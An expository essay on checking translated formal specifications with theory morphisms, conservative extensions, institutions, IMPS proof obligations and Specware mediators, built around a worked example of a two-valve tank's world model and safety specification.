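# Theory morphisms and conservative extensions as checks on translated formal specifications

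## What does it mean to move a formal specification to a new vocabulary?

A formal specification describes, in mathematical logic, how a system and its surroundings behave and what the system must do. Engineers write specifications so that they can prove things about a system instead of only testing it. Every specification has a vocabulary, the names for the things, quantities and properties that its sentences are about. The vocabulary can change when, for example, a tank with one thermometer gets a second, or a word gets a new definition. The old sentences then no longer fit, and someone has to rewrite them.

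Rewriting a formal specification in a new vocabulary is a translation, which can lose a requirement or add a claim that nobody intended. Mathematical logic and algebraic specification (the branch of computer science that treats specifications as mathematical objects) offer a check against each error. A *theory morphism* is a translation under which everything provable in the original specification is still provable, in translated form, in the new one. A *conservative extension* enlarges a specification without making any new statements in the old vocabulary provable.

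### A tank with two valves

A tank of liquid has a temperature and two relief valves, A and B. Its engineers rely on one fact, which they label W: the valves are never both open. They want one guarantee, φ: whenever the temperature is above 100, A or B is open. In symbols:

W: ∀t ¬(A(t) ∧ B(t))

φ: ∀t (temp(t) > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t))

Here ∀t means "at every time t", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (one or both), and → means "if … then".

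The *signature* of a specification is its vocabulary, which logicians more often call a language (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Institution Theory*). In first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", a standard signature has names for sorts (kinds of thing), functions and predicates (Farrell, Monahan and Power 2022, *Building Specifications in the Event-B Institution*). The tank specification's signature has two sorts, times and numbers. It has one function, temp, which takes a time to a number, and two predicates, A and B, each true or false at a given time. It also includes the number 100 and the relation >, which keep their ordinary meaning throughout.

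A *sentence* is a formula with no free variables. ∀t A(t) is a sentence, but A(t) is not, because its truth depends on t. The *axioms* are the sentences that the author of the specification lays down, here W and φ, and a *theorem* is any sentence that follows from them. Suppose the temperature at some time is above 100. Then φ implies that at least one valve is open, and W implies that they are not both open. So it is a theorem that exactly one valve is open whenever the temperature is above 100, although this doesn't follow from either axiom alone.

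A *theory* is a signature together with its axioms and everything that follows from them. McNulty (1986), in *Alfred Tarski and undecidable theories*, defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. On this definition, the wording of the axioms does not matter. An engineer could replace φ with "whenever the temperature is above 100 and A is shut, B is open" and still have the same theory, since each version follows from the other.

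A *model* of a theory is a situation the theory describes, represented by a structure that gives every symbol a meaning and makes all the axioms true. For example, suppose the temperature is 80, 105 and 110 at three moments, A is open only at the second, and B is open only at the third. Both axioms hold, so this is a model. W would fail if A were also open at the third moment, and φ would fail if B were shut then. In first-order logic, a sentence is a theorem if and only if it is true in every model, so one model in which it is false is enough to show that it is not a theorem. "Whenever the temperature is above 100, A is open" is false at the third moment of this model, so it does not follow from W and φ.

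The engineers may well have left that gap in the tank's specification deliberately, because they have no view on which valve should open and want whoever builds the controller to choose. Maibaum, Veloso and Sadler defend this practice in *A Theory of Abstract Data Types for Program Development*. They specify an operation that picks an element from a finite set of numbers, and their only axiom for it is that the element picked from a non-empty set belongs to that set. For the set {0, 1}, one can prove that the result is 0 or 1, but not which. They regard this as correct, because a specification that settled the choice would fix too much too early. What a theory leaves open is therefore part of its content, and a translation can fail to preserve it.

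A theory is *consistent* if no sentence and its negation are both theorems. Everything follows from a contradiction, so every sentence is a theorem of an inconsistent theory. A first-order theory is consistent exactly when it has a model, so the three moments above show that W and φ are consistent.

### World models and safety specifications

W is a *world model*, a set of axioms describing how the system's environment behaves. φ is a *safety specification*, a set of axioms stating what must hold for the system to count as safe. Both terms are current in research on guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses them for systems much larger than a tank. There, a world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A third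 component, the verifier, supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. Many of the paper's intended world models are probabilistic, and its specifications may need richer logics than first-order logic, but the tank example omits these complications.

(The word "model" now has two senses, which is unfortunate but too well established to change. A world model is a set of axioms. A model in the logician's sense is a structure in which axioms are true. The world model W has a great many models.)

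In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, the safety specification φ is "expressed in terms of the world model" W. If φ can use only the names that W provides, then changing those names forces somebody to rewrite φ, even when nobody has changed their mind about what is safe.

World models get new variables largely because the right level of detail is hard to choose in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a description of the world fine enough to state the safety specifications of interest. They note that a more abstract description can make a specification easier to state, or a proof easier to find, but may predict less accurately. Engineers who start with a coarse description will sometimes have to refine it. Some of the learning methods that Dalrymple and colleagues survey do this routinely, either by revising a theory as data arrive or by adding detail step by step to a rough three-dimensional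 model of a scene. Variables can also disappear when a redesign makes a distinction pointless. A variable can also keep its name while its meaning changes, which is probably the easiest change to miss.

### Three changes to the tank

The tank can undergo each of these. Write W′ and φ′ for the world model and the safety specification after the change.

Suppose first that the engineers find the liquid hotter at the top than at the bottom, so they *split* temp into two functions, top and bot. The old condition "temp(t) > 100" could then become "top(t) > 100", "top(t) > 100 or bot(t) > 100", or a condition on the average of the two, which are different requirements. If the top is at 90 and the bottom at 120, the average is 105, so a version of φ′ about top alone allows both valves to stay shut, but the other two versions do not.

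In another redesign, the engineers replace both valves with a single larger one, V, so they have to *merge* A and B. The natural new guarantee is that V is open whenever the temperature is above 100. It is less clear what should happen to W, which was about a pair of valves.

The third change leaves every symbol in place but changes what "open" means. In the old model it meant *commanded open*, so A(t) was true if the controller had commanded valve A to open. In the new model it means *measured more than 90% open* by a position sensor. The sentence φ therefore holds in different situations. A valve that has stuck shut despite a command to open counts as open in the old model but not in the new one, while a valve that has jammed open without a command counts as open only in the new one. The fact W used to describe the control software's commands, so a programmer could make sure it was true.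 It now describes the measured positions of hardware and may be false, because if A closes slowly and B opens quickly, both can be more than 90% open for a moment even though the controller never commanded both to be open at once.

### No less and no more

Two questions arise whenever somebody makes such a change.

- *No less*: does the new specification still require everything that the old one did?
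- *No more*: does it require anything further?

It is tempting to answer them by laying the two texts side by side. The merged valve shows why this fails. Suppose an engineer merges A and B by search and replace, putting V wherever either letter stood:

W′: ∀t ¬(V(t) ∧ V(t))

φ′: ∀t (temp(t) > 100 → V(t) ∨ V(t))

The new text matches the old one line for line, with two letters changed. But "V and V" is equivalent to V, so W′ now means that the valve is never open, while φ′ requires it to be open when the temperature is above 100. Together they imply that the temperature never goes above 100. The old axioms did not imply this, since they have a model in which the temperature reaches 110.

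A consistency test would not catch this error, because a tank that stays at 80 with its valve shut is a model of W′ and φ′. But the theory has no moments when the temperature is above 100, so every statement about such moments is a theorem, including both that the valve is then open and that it is then shut. An engineer could "prove" any safety property of an overheated tank. With slightly different axioms, the theory would have been inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a minimal example of this, in which a translation sends two symbols p₁ and p₂ to a single symbol p and so turns the consistent sentence "not p₁, and p₂" into the contradiction "not p, and p".

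Now suppose the engineer notices the problem and deletes W′. A reader comparing the texts can see that a line is gone, but not whether a requirement is gone too. Deleting a line loses nothing if the line follows from those that remain. W′ does not follow from them, so, judged by the literal translation, the new text is missing something. But a rule against opening two valves at once has no evident meaning for a tank with one valve, so it is unclear whether the omission matters. That depends on what A and B are supposed to correspond to in the new design, which neither text specifies.

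Comparing the old theory with the new one therefore requires an explicit *translation*, σ, which sends each old symbol to a symbol or expression of the new vocabulary, and so each old sentence s to a new sentence σ(s). Search and replace is one such translation, with σ(A(t)) = σ(B(t)) = V(t). Once σ is fixed, both questions become exact. "No less" holds if σ(s) is a theorem of the new theory for every theorem s of the old one. "No more" holds if an old sentence s is a theorem of the old theory whenever σ(s) is a theorem of the new one. The conditions are converses, and a translation can satisfy either without the other. Both cover infinitely many sentences, so nobody can check them one sentence at a time, but proving a finite list of obligations is often enough to establish "no less".

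The new theory can have new content and still satisfy "no more". After the temperature split, the engineers may add an axiom that the bottom is never hotter than the top. Under the translation that sends temp to the larger of top and bot, this adds nothing about temp, since any temperature record the old axioms allowed is still possible in a tank whose top and bottom are equally hot. If they also add an axiom that top never exceeds 150, "no more" fails, because the new theory now restricts the old vocabulary further by ruling out a temp of 160, which the old axioms allowed.

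An extra requirement in φ′ may exclude a design that was acceptable before, but it does not make the system look safer than it is. An extra axiom in W′ can make it look safer, because the axiom is an assumption and the verifier no longer has to consider the situations it excludes. If the limit of 150 is wrong, proofs that rely on it may not apply when the tank is most dangerous.

### Where the ideas came from

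The "no less" question is the older of the two in its modern form. Alfred Tarski introduced interpretability in 1953, in a book with Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson, to study which theories are undecidable. Roughly, one theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns all its theorems into theorems of the other. Rod Burstall and Joseph Goguen brought maps between theories into computing with a 1977 paper on putting theories together to make specifications, and with their language Clear, which builds large specifications out of small ones. Sannella explains that they wanted to spare readers "pages densely packed with axioms". Their later theory of institutions extended the approach to almost any logical system, under a maxim that Farrell and colleagues quote, "Truth is invariant under change of notation". A group around Tom Maibaum brought in conservative extension, already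 a standard notion in logic. They defined an implementation of one specification by another as an interpretation of the first in a conservative extension of the second, and in 1987 Władysław Turski and Maibaum published a book on the approach, *The Specification of Computer Programs*. In *Specware*, Srinivas and Jüllig (1994) credit that book with the notion of refinement that they built into a working system for developing programs from specifications. In *Conservative extensions, interpretations between theories and all that!*, Maibaum (1997) judged general interpretations less fundamental than the group had once thought.

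## How does a theory morphism show that nothing was lost?

The simplest change of vocabulary is a renaming. Suppose the tank's engineers adopt a house style that uses T for the temperature and N and S for the north and south valves. The translation σ sends temp to T, A to N and B to S, and leaves times, numbers, 100 and > unchanged. This kind of translation is a *signature morphism*. It sends each sort, function and predicate in the old vocabulary to one of the same kind in the new vocabulary, so that inputs and outputs still match. Since temp takes a time to a number, T must do so too.

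A signature morphism need not use every new symbol, so the new vocabulary can include a predicate that the old one lacked, such as one for an alarm. The morphism can also map two old symbols to the same new one, as happened when search and replace changed both A and B to V.

### Sentences go forward, models come back

To translate a sentence, one replaces each symbol by its counterpart and leaves the variables and the logical words alone. So σ(φ) is

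∀t (T(t) > 100 → N(t) ∨ S(t)).

Models move in the opposite direction, from the new vocabulary to the old. Any structure M′ for the new vocabulary has a *reduct* along σ, written M′|σ, which is the old-vocabulary structure in which each old symbol means what its translation means in M′. Suppose in M′ the temperature T is 80, 105 and 110 at three moments, N is open only at the second, S is open only at the third, and the alarm sounds at the third. In the reduct, temp takes those three values, A is open only at the second moment and B only at the third. The reduct omits the alarm because no old symbol maps to it.

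Sentences and reducts fit together by a rule called the *satisfaction condition*. For every old sentence ψ and every new structure M′,

M′ satisfies σ(ψ) exactly when M′|σ satisfies ψ.

In *Proof Scores*, a survey of a method for verifying systems by rewriting equations, Riesco, Ogata and colleagues (2025) say that many important developments in modularity (building specifications from parts) depend on this condition. The condition holds for a simple formula such as A(t) by the definition of the reduct. It carries over to longer sentences because "not", "and" and "for all" work the same way in both structures, and both have the same times and numbers.

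The merged valve is a good test. In a structure where V is open at the second moment, the translation of W, "never V and V", is false. In the reduct, A and B both have the meaning of V, so both are open at the second moment and W is false too.

### Institutions

Very little of this depends on first-order logic. Goguen and Burstall's notion of an *institution* captures what it does depend on. An institution has four parts:

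- signatures, and the morphisms between them;
- for each signature a set of sentences, and for each morphism a way to translate them;
- for each signature a collection of models, and for each morphism a way to take reducts;
- for each signature a satisfaction relation, which settles which models satisfy which sentences.

The satisfaction condition must then hold for every morphism. The definition leaves open what counts as a signature, a sentence or a model. Knapp, Mossakowski and Roggenbach (2014) use this freedom in *An Institutional Framework for Heterogeneous Formal Development in UML* to treat software diagrams as institutions, although people don't usually call a diagram a logic.

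Goguen and Burstall proposed the idea for a practical reason. The number of logics used in computing had exploded, and it has kept growing since, according to Diaconescu's *Introducing H, an institution-based formal specification and verification language* (2019). A common framework lets a single definition of "theory morphism", and a single proof about it, serve every logic that fits, so that each new logic doesn't need its own account of theories, translations and modules. Diaconescu mentions an informal thesis that any logic fits, but advises some skepticism about it. Fitting a logic into the framework can also be hard, since it may require reconsidering concepts as basic as variables and quantifiers.

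A logic that fits the definition of an institution also gets standard operations for building specifications. Farrell and colleagues defined an institution for Event-B, an industrial specification language, largely because Event-B lacked such operations. One of them, written "SP with σ", moves a specification SP into a new vocabulary. Its models are the new-vocabulary structures whose reducts are models of SP. "No less" can therefore also be understood in terms of models. The new theory keeps everything in SP if each of its models is also a model of "SP with σ".

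### Why the axioms are enough

A theory morphism has to translate every theorem of the old theory into a theorem of the new one. The old tank theory has infinitely many theorems but only two axioms, W and φ. If the new theory proves σ(W) and σ(φ), it also proves the translation of every other theorem.

One way to show this is to translate proofs. Consider the theorem that exactly one valve is open whenever the temperature is above 100. For any time t with temp(t) > 100, its proof derives A(t) ∨ B(t) from φ and ¬(A(t) ∧ B(t)) from W, then combines them. We can translate this proof by applying σ to every line. Steps that use a rule of logic remain correct because the rules depend only on the logical words, which σ doesn't change. Steps that cited W or φ now cite σ(W) or σ(φ). These may not be axioms of the new theory, but they are theorems of it, so we can insert their proofs. The result is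 a complete proof, in the new theory, that exactly one of N and S is open whenever T is above 100.

The same argument works for far richer systems. *Formalizing Representation Theorems for a Logical Framework with Rewriting* (2025) carries it out for a logical framework, a formal language for writing down many different logics and their proofs. The argument is by induction on how a derivation was built, and it requires showing that translation respects substitution and the framework's built-in computation rules.

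The other way uses reducts. Let M′ be any model of the new theory. It satisfies σ(W) and σ(φ), so by the satisfaction condition its reduct satisfies W and φ and is therefore a model of the old theory. Every old theorem ψ is true in that reduct, so σ(ψ) is true in M′, again by the satisfaction condition. Since M′ was arbitrary, σ(ψ) is a theorem of the new theory.

Translating proofs yields a machine-checkable proof of each translated theorem. The argument from reducts yields no proofs, but it works in any institution, even one for which nobody has written down a proof system. It also extends to *interpretations* in mathematical logic, which can send a symbol to a whole formula instead of just renaming it. *Rigid Theories* (2026) states that each interpretation still comes with a map from models of the new theory back to models of the old, with the same equivalence between a sentence and its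 translation.

### The five obligations in IMPS

A *proof obligation* is a sentence that someone must prove in the new theory before the translation counts as a theory morphism. For a signature morphism in first-order logic, the only nontrivial obligations are the translated axioms. More flexible translations have further obligations, which the prover IMPS (Interactive Mathematical Proof System) generates automatically.

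An IMPS translation can send an old constant or function to any suitable expression of the new theory, where a signature morphism allows only a symbol. (Specware's interpretations achieve something similar by first defining a new symbol for the expression.) It can also send an old sort to just part of a new one. Suppose the new tank model covers times before the tank went into service, which the old model ignored. The old sort of times then corresponds to a predicate InService on the new times. "For all t" has to become "for all t in service", so the translation of φ is

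∀t (InService(t) → (T(t) > 100 → N(t) ∨ S(t))).

Facts that the old logic supplied for free now need proof. The prover's manual, in IMPS's *Theory Interpretations*, lists five kinds of obligation.

- *Axiom obligations* are the translations of the old axioms.
- *Definition obligations* are the translations of the old definitions. Suppose the old specification defined "relieving" to mean that A or B is open, and the engineers send it to a predicate "venting" that already exists in the new model. They must then prove that the tank is venting exactly when N or S is open. If they leave "relieving" out of the translation, IMPS works out a counterpart from the definition.
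- *Sort nonemptiness obligations* state that the counterpart of each old sort has at least one member. Here, some time must be in service. If none were, the translation of φ would be true whatever the valves did.
- *Constant sort obligations* state that the counterpart of each old constant has a value of the right sort. If the old specification had a name for the moment of first filling, the counterpart of that moment must be in service.
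- *Sort inclusion obligations* apply when one old sort lies inside another. If the old specification had a sort of night-time moments within the sort of times, the counterpart of the first must lie within the counterpart of the second.

Functions count as constants in the logic of IMPS, so the fourth kind also covers the requirement that operations on elements of the chosen part give results in that part. Farmer (1994), in *Theory Interpretation in Simple Type Theory*, gives an algebraic example. A group is a set with an operation that can always be undone, and a field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The nonzero elements of a field form a group under multiplication, so a translation can map "group element" to "nonzero element" and the group operation to multiplication restricted to those elements. The product of two nonzero elements must then be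 nonzero. The restricted multiplication has no value at zero, which is one reason Farmer uses a logic that allows functions to be undefined for some inputs.

In the manual, an "interpretation" is a translation that preserves theorems. The manual's *Interpretation Theorem* states that a translation is an interpretation if each of its obligations is a theorem of the new theory. The converse also holds, because every obligation is the translation of something the old theory proves. So if an obligation is false in some model of the new theory, the translation does not preserve every theorem. An obligation that nobody has managed to prove may still be a theorem, so it doesn't show whether anything was lost.

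The number of kinds depends on the logic. Farmer's account of ordinary first-order logic has four, with no sort inclusions because the logic has no subsorts. *Theory Morphisms in Church's Type Theory with Quotation and Evaluation* (2017) treats a logic whose expressions can refer to other expressions, and it needs at least seven.

### From monoids to addition

The manual's own example starts from the theory of monoids. A *monoid* is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, one that leaves everything unchanged when combined with it. The real numbers form a monoid under addition, with 0 as the identity. To say so in IMPS, the user writes a short form that names the old theory (monoids) and the new one (real arithmetic) and gives three pairs:

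- the sort of monoid elements ↦ the real numbers
- the identity e ↦ 0
- the operation ** ↦ +

The monoid theory already contains real arithmetic, and one further line keeps it fixed. The tank's 100 and > stay fixed in the same sense.

In the first of two steps, IMPS checks the syntax and builds the translation. It rejects a form that does not specify a translation, but this step does not yet show that the translation preserves theorems.

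The second step deals with the obligations, which here amount to (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), 0 + x = x and x + 0 = x, along with trivial facts such as 0 being a real number. IMPS generates the obligations that are not trivially theorems and removes any that are instances of theorems already stored. If the user requests it, as in this example, IMPS also removes those that its simplifier can prove. If none remain, it marks the translation as an interpretation. Otherwise it prints an error message listing the remaining obligations, and the user has to prove them, store them as theorems and submit the form again.

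It makes sense for people to choose the pairs, because this takes judgement and a machine can't determine that the engineers mean N by A. A machine can then list the obligations, and a person only has to deal with the hard ones.

After that, every theorem about monoids is available for addition at no further cost. Farmer and Zvigelsky (2023), in *Monoid Theory in Alonzo*, do this systematically in a successor to the IMPS logic. Their theory of monoids has two axioms, and when they send it to another theory by a plain renaming, the two translated axioms are the only obligations with any content. They can then carry over, for instance, the theorem that a monoid has only one identity element. (They prove their theorems in ordinary mathematical prose, without machine checking, because they care more about readability than certification.)

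A theory morphism can also run from a theory to itself. The IMPS manual has one that reverses the order of multiplication in a group, which turns the left cancellation law into the right one. The tank's theory has one that swaps A and B. The swap turns W and φ each into a sentence equivalent to the original, so anything the engineers prove about A, such as "if the tank is above 100 and A is shut, B is open", also holds with the valves exchanged.

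### The obligations for a renamed tank

For the plain renaming, with no in-service predicate, the five kinds come to this:

| Kind of obligation | What the new theory must prove | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | ∀t ¬(N(t) ∧ S(t)), from W | A proof |
| Axiom | ∀t (T(t) > 100 → N(t) ∨ S(t)), from φ | A proof |
| Definition | Nothing, since the old theory defines no symbols | None |
| Sort nonemptiness | There is a time, and there is a number | None: sorts go to whole sorts |
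| Constant sort | T, N, S and 100 are of the right kinds | None: the signature says so |
| Sort inclusion | Nothing, since neither sort lies inside the other | None |

If the engineers produced W′ and φ′ by renaming, the two sentences that need proof are already axioms, and each proof is one line long. The check becomes useful when someone has rewritten φ′ by hand. If φ′ now requires N or S to be open whenever T is above 95, the old guarantee still follows, because any temperature above 100 is also above 95. If the threshold is 105 instead, a model of the new theory can include a tank at 102 with both valves shut. The reduct of that model violates φ, so the obligation fails and the engineers have a concrete case to examine.

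The search-and-replace merger of A and B into V also passes. Its axioms are exactly the translations of W and φ, so every obligation holds immediately. However, the merged theory implies that the temperature never exceeds 100, which the old theory did not. A theory morphism doesn't rule out such additions, only the loss of existing consequences.

### What if the new theory is inconsistent?

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including every obligation. Suppose the engineers keep the merged valve and add to W′ a fact from the maintenance log, that the temperature once went above 100. The theory now contradicts itself, so it meets both obligations for the tank. Worse, an automatic prover that finds the contradiction can use it to discharge the whole list quickly, which will look like success to the engineers.

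I think the objection is decisive against reading a completed list of obligations as a certificate of quality by itself.

 The remedy is a separate proof that the new theory is consistent.

The direct way is to exhibit a model, as the three moments did for W and φ. Another is to translate the new theory into one that is already trusted. The IMPS manual suggests doing this for every new theory, with real arithmetic as a possible foundation. For the renamed tank, let real numbers stand for times, let T be 80 at every time, and let N and S never be open. Both axioms become trivial truths of arithmetic, so the tank theory is consistent if real arithmetic is. *Relative normalization* (2023) notes that this method doesn't require constructing a domain for the model, because some or all of the trusted theory's objects can serve as one.

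That proof is a little too easy, because the merged valve, without the log entry, passes the same test. A safety specification needs a model in which the dangerous situation occurs, so a better test adds the sentence "at some time the temperature is above 100" to the theory before checking consistency. The merged valve then correctly fails, while the renamed tank still passes, with a model in which T(t) equals t, N is open exactly when t is above 100, and S stays shut.

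A theory morphism also guarantees that the old theory is consistent if the new one is. If the new theory has a model, the reduct of that model is a model of the old theory, a result Farmer calls relative satisfiability. One can also argue from proofs, as *Proofs for Free in the λΠ-Calculus Modulo Theory* (2024) does for a logical framework, because a proof of a contradiction in the old theory would translate into a proof of a contradiction in the new one. So if the engineers have a recorded run of the new tank that satisfies all the new axioms, they can read it back through σ and learn that the old specification was consistent too. The old theory's consistency does not guarantee the new theory's, since a consistent theory can have a theory morphism into an inconsistent one, as in the maintenance log example.

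### When the logic changes too

Sometimes the engineers change the logic along with the vocabulary. Suppose they first wrote φ as "always, if hot, then A or B" in a temporal logic, which has a built-in word for "always" and no variables for times. To use a first-order prover, they must make the times explicit, so "always" becomes "for every t" and "hot" becomes "hot at t". A signature morphism cannot make this change because the old and new sentences belong to different institutions.

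An institution *comorphism* translates one logic into another. It maps each signature of the first logic to a signature of the second, translates sentences from the first to the second, and translates models from the second to the first. Its satisfaction condition requires that a model of the second logic satisfy a translated sentence exactly when the corresponding model of the first satisfies the original. Farrell and colleagues describe its typical use as embedding a simpler logic in a richer one. An ordinary theory morphism can then map the translated theory to another theory within the second logic.

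Industrial software design often calls for this. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) has 14 types of diagram, and Knapp and colleagues report that a typical project at one aerospace company easily involves eight. They propose to give each type its own institution and link the institutions by maps, rather than express every diagram in one enormous logic.

Rosenberger, Bensalem and colleagues (2020) did this for state machines in *Institution-based Encoding and Verification of Simple UML State Machines in CASL/SPASS*. State machines are diagrams that show how a system moves between states in response to events. Their example is a counter with two states. The event inc(x) adds x to the count if the total would not exceed 4, and reset returns the count to 0 once the machine has reached its second state. The safety property is that the count never exceeds 4. The target language is CASL, the Common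 Algebraic Specification Language, which is based on first-order logic.

Earlier attempts had treated a state machine itself as a sentence, true in a model that has exactly the machine's transitions. This broke the satisfaction condition. If the new signature has states that the old one lacks, taking a reduct removes those states and their transitions, so a machine can be true in the reduct while its translation is false in the original model. Rosenberger and colleagues therefore used a modal logic, which describes what can or must happen after an event, as an intermediate step. Its signatures do not include states, and its sentences can require some transitions and forbid others. An algorithm turns each state machine into a single sentence of this logic that has exactly the same models as the machine.

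The comorphism maps the modal logic to CASL. Each signature becomes a small CASL theory with a sort for configurations (a state together with a value of the count) and predicates for "initial", "transition" and "reachable". The theory also needs axioms, for example that there is an initial configuration. A comorphism that maps signatures to theories is called *theoroidal*. Each modal sentence gains a variable for the current configuration, much as the tank's "always" gained the variable t. Keeping only the reachable configurations of a CASL model and the transitions between them turns it back into a model of the modal logic. The satisfaction condition follows by induction on the structure of sentences, with one case for each way of forming a sentence.

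Rosenberger and colleagues used the toolset Hets to pass the result to SPASS, an automatic first-order prover, which proved that the count is at most 4 in every reachable configuration. SPASS cannot handle the CASL construct that exactly defines "reachable", so they used a looser description and an induction axiom. The looser description has more models, but they include the intended ones, so a property that holds in all of them also holds in the intended ones. They also simplified the formulas first and supplied lemmas that split the proof into cases.

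The satisfaction condition guarantees that whatever follows in the old logic still follows, in translation, in the new one. Using a CASL proof to establish a fact about the state machine in the diagram requires the converse, which the condition does not guarantee. For the converse to hold, any counterexample in the old logic must show up in some CASL model. This is true for the counter, because a run that broke the limit of 4 could be reproduced with CASL configurations.

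No comorphism covers the initial step, when a person types the machine into the first logic. In the paper's diagram, inc(x) can keep the counter in its first state if the new total is *at most* 4, but in the textual version for Hets, the total must be *less than* 4. Both versions respect the limit, so the safety property still holds, but they are different machines, and each has a correct translation into CASL.

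## How is a specification carried over when variables are split, merged or redefined?

A signature morphism maps each old symbol to a single new symbol, so it cannot handle the split temperature. Mapping temp to either top or bot ignores the other end of the tank. The engineers want the larger of the two readings, which is the expression max(top(t), bot(t)) rather than a single symbol.

*Refinement by interpretation in π-institutions* (Rodrigues, Martins and colleagues, 2011) points out that sorts can cause the same trouble. Suppose two functions return the same sort in the old specification but different sorts in the new one. A signature morphism would have to map the old sort to both new sorts, but it can map each sort to only one. The tank example would have this problem if the old model used plain numbers for both temperature and flow rate, and the new one had a separate sort for degrees.

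Rodrigues and colleagues respond by letting a translation send one sentence to a set of sentences. The guarantee φ could then become a pair, one about top and one about bot:

∀t (top(t) > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t))

∀t (bot(t) > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t))

Together these are equivalent to φ for the larger reading. Doubling works less well for other sentences. "The temperature is above 100 at some time" would become the claim that top and bot are each above 100 at some time, whereas the larger reading is above 100 whenever at least one of them is. A simpler remedy is to define the missing symbol in the new vocabulary first, then map the old symbol to it.

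### The mediating specification

Specware, developed at the Kestrel Institute in Palo Alto, works this way. Srinivas and Jüllig judge theory morphisms "too weak" for the steps that normally occur in software development, and build Specware on *interpretations* instead. An interpretation is a pair of theory morphisms with a common destination:

Old → Old-as-New ← New

The specification in the middle is the *mediator*, and the arrow from New into it must be a definitional extension. In a strict definitional extension, different symbols of New stay different in the mediator, and everything in the mediator that isn't from New is a defined sort or operation. The general form also allows renaming. The mediator therefore contains the new theory plus vocabulary defined from it, and the old theory maps into the mediator.

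Srinivas and McDonald (1996), in *The Architecture of Specware, a Formal Software Development System*, give a short, complete example. The old theory has one relation, lt ("less than"), with two axioms: nothing is less than itself, and if x is less than y and y less than z, then x is less than z. The new theory is about the natural numbers and has only zero and a successor operation, so it has no relation that lt can be translated to. The mediator imports the numbers and defines a relation nat-lt in two clauses: nothing is less than zero, and x is less than the successor of y exactly when x is less than y or equal to y. The translation sends lt to nat-lt, and both translated axioms can then be proved by induction.

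The mediator adds only definitions because, if engineers could add any axiom to it, they could add the translation of φ itself, and the obligation for φ would hold whatever the new theory required. Definitions don't allow this. As Pavlovic and Smith (2003) explain in *Software Development by Refinement*, a definition comes with implicit axioms that the defined thing exists and is unique, so each model of the new theory expands to the mediator in exactly one way. To get from a new model to an old one, one works out the defined symbols and then takes the reduct.

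### Splitting the temperature

For the split tank, the mediator is the new theory plus one line:

temp(t) = max(top(t), bot(t))

If the vocabulary has no symbol for the maximum, the engineers can define temp(t) as the number x such that either x = top(t) and bot(t) ≤ x, or x = bot(t) and top(t) ≤ x. Such a number always exists because any two readings are comparable, and it is unique because both clauses apply only when the readings are equal. The condition "temp(t) is one of the two readings" is not a definition, because it allows two values whenever the readings differ.

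The valves keep their names, so the translation of W is W. The translation of φ is

∀t (max(top(t), bot(t)) > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t)),

or, without the maximum,

∀t (top(t) > 100 ∨ bot(t) > 100 → A(t) ∨ B(t)).

This sentence has to be provable in the new theory. If the engineers wrote φ′ about top alone, the obligation fails, because a tank at 90 on top and 120 at the bottom can have both valves shut, and its expansion has temp equal to 120. The engineers cannot use the proof obligations to decide whether the maximum was a better choice than, say, the mean.

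### When the old things are only some of the new things

Srinivas and Jüllig's main example represents total orders as sequences. A total order on a finite collection puts its members in a line, so the sequence ⟨b, a, c⟩ can record that b comes first, then a, then c. A sequence represents a total order if and only if it contains no duplicates. In ⟨a, b, a⟩, for example, a comes before b and b comes before a, which no total order allows.

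The mediator therefore defines a *subsort* containing the sequences that satisfy the predicate "has no duplicates". It then defines the operations on orders in terms of operations on sequences. For instance, x precedes y in a sequence if some position holding x comes before some position holding y.

Sentences about all orders must become sentences about all duplicate-free sequences. Take the old axiom that no order o puts two elements each before the other:

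∀o ∀x ∀y ¬(precedes(o, x, y) ∧ precedes(o, y, x))

Its translation is

∀s (NoDup(s) → ∀x ∀y ¬(precedes(s, x, y) ∧ precedes(s, y, x))).

Without the condition NoDup(s), the sentence would be false, with ⟨a, b, a⟩ as a counterexample. The condition restricts the sequences just as InService restricted the tank's times. Existential sentences need "and" instead of "if", so "for some x, …" becomes "for some x, U(x) and …", where the predicate U picks out the relevant new things. IMPS makes these changes automatically. It also restricts the variables bound by function notation and by the phrase "the x such that".

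Writing "if" instead of "and" in the existential case is an easy mistake, and the resulting sentence is almost always true. For the tank, "for some t, if t is in service then the temperature is above 100" holds if there is at least one time when the tank is not in service. The consistency test for a safety specification adds an existential sentence saying that the temperature is above 100 at some time. If that sentence is translated with "if", the test would pass even for a theory in which a tank in service can never overheat.

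Subsorts also create proof obligations. Smith's slides *Specware Technologies* give the example of a function f that accepts only even numbers. Wherever a specification applies f to an expression, someone has to prove that the expression's value is even. Operations on a subsort must also return results in that subsort. For example, appending an element to a duplicate-free sequence keeps it free of duplicates only if the element wasn't already there, so the definition needs a separate case for elements that were.

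### When several new things stand for one old thing

Some elements of a partial order may not be comparable, so a single line cannot represent the order. Srinivas and Jüllig use graphs, in which an arrow from x to y can record that x comes before y. A graph with a cycle, such as a → b → a, does not represent an order, so the mediator again starts with a subsort, the acyclic graphs.

Different graphs can represent the same order. If a graph has arrows from a to b and from b to c, a comes before c whether or not the graph also has an arrow from a to c. Srinivas and Jüllig treat two acyclic graphs as the same partial order if they have the same *transitive closure*, the graph obtained by adding an arrow from x to y wherever a path leads from x to y. The mediator then forms a *quotient sort*, whose elements are classes of equivalent graphs.

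In the translation, "these two orders are equal" becomes "these two graphs have the same transitive closure". Every operation on orders must give the same result for graphs that are equivalent in this sense. "x comes before y" can therefore be defined as "there is a path from x to y", but not as "there is an arrow from x to y", because an arrow from a to c may be present in one graph and missing from an equivalent one.

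The same replacement appears in the programs that Specware generates. Srinivas and McDonald show Lisp code that stores a bag, a collection where repetitions count but order doesn't, as an ordinary list. The equality test for bags becomes a function that checks whether one list is a rearrangement of the other.

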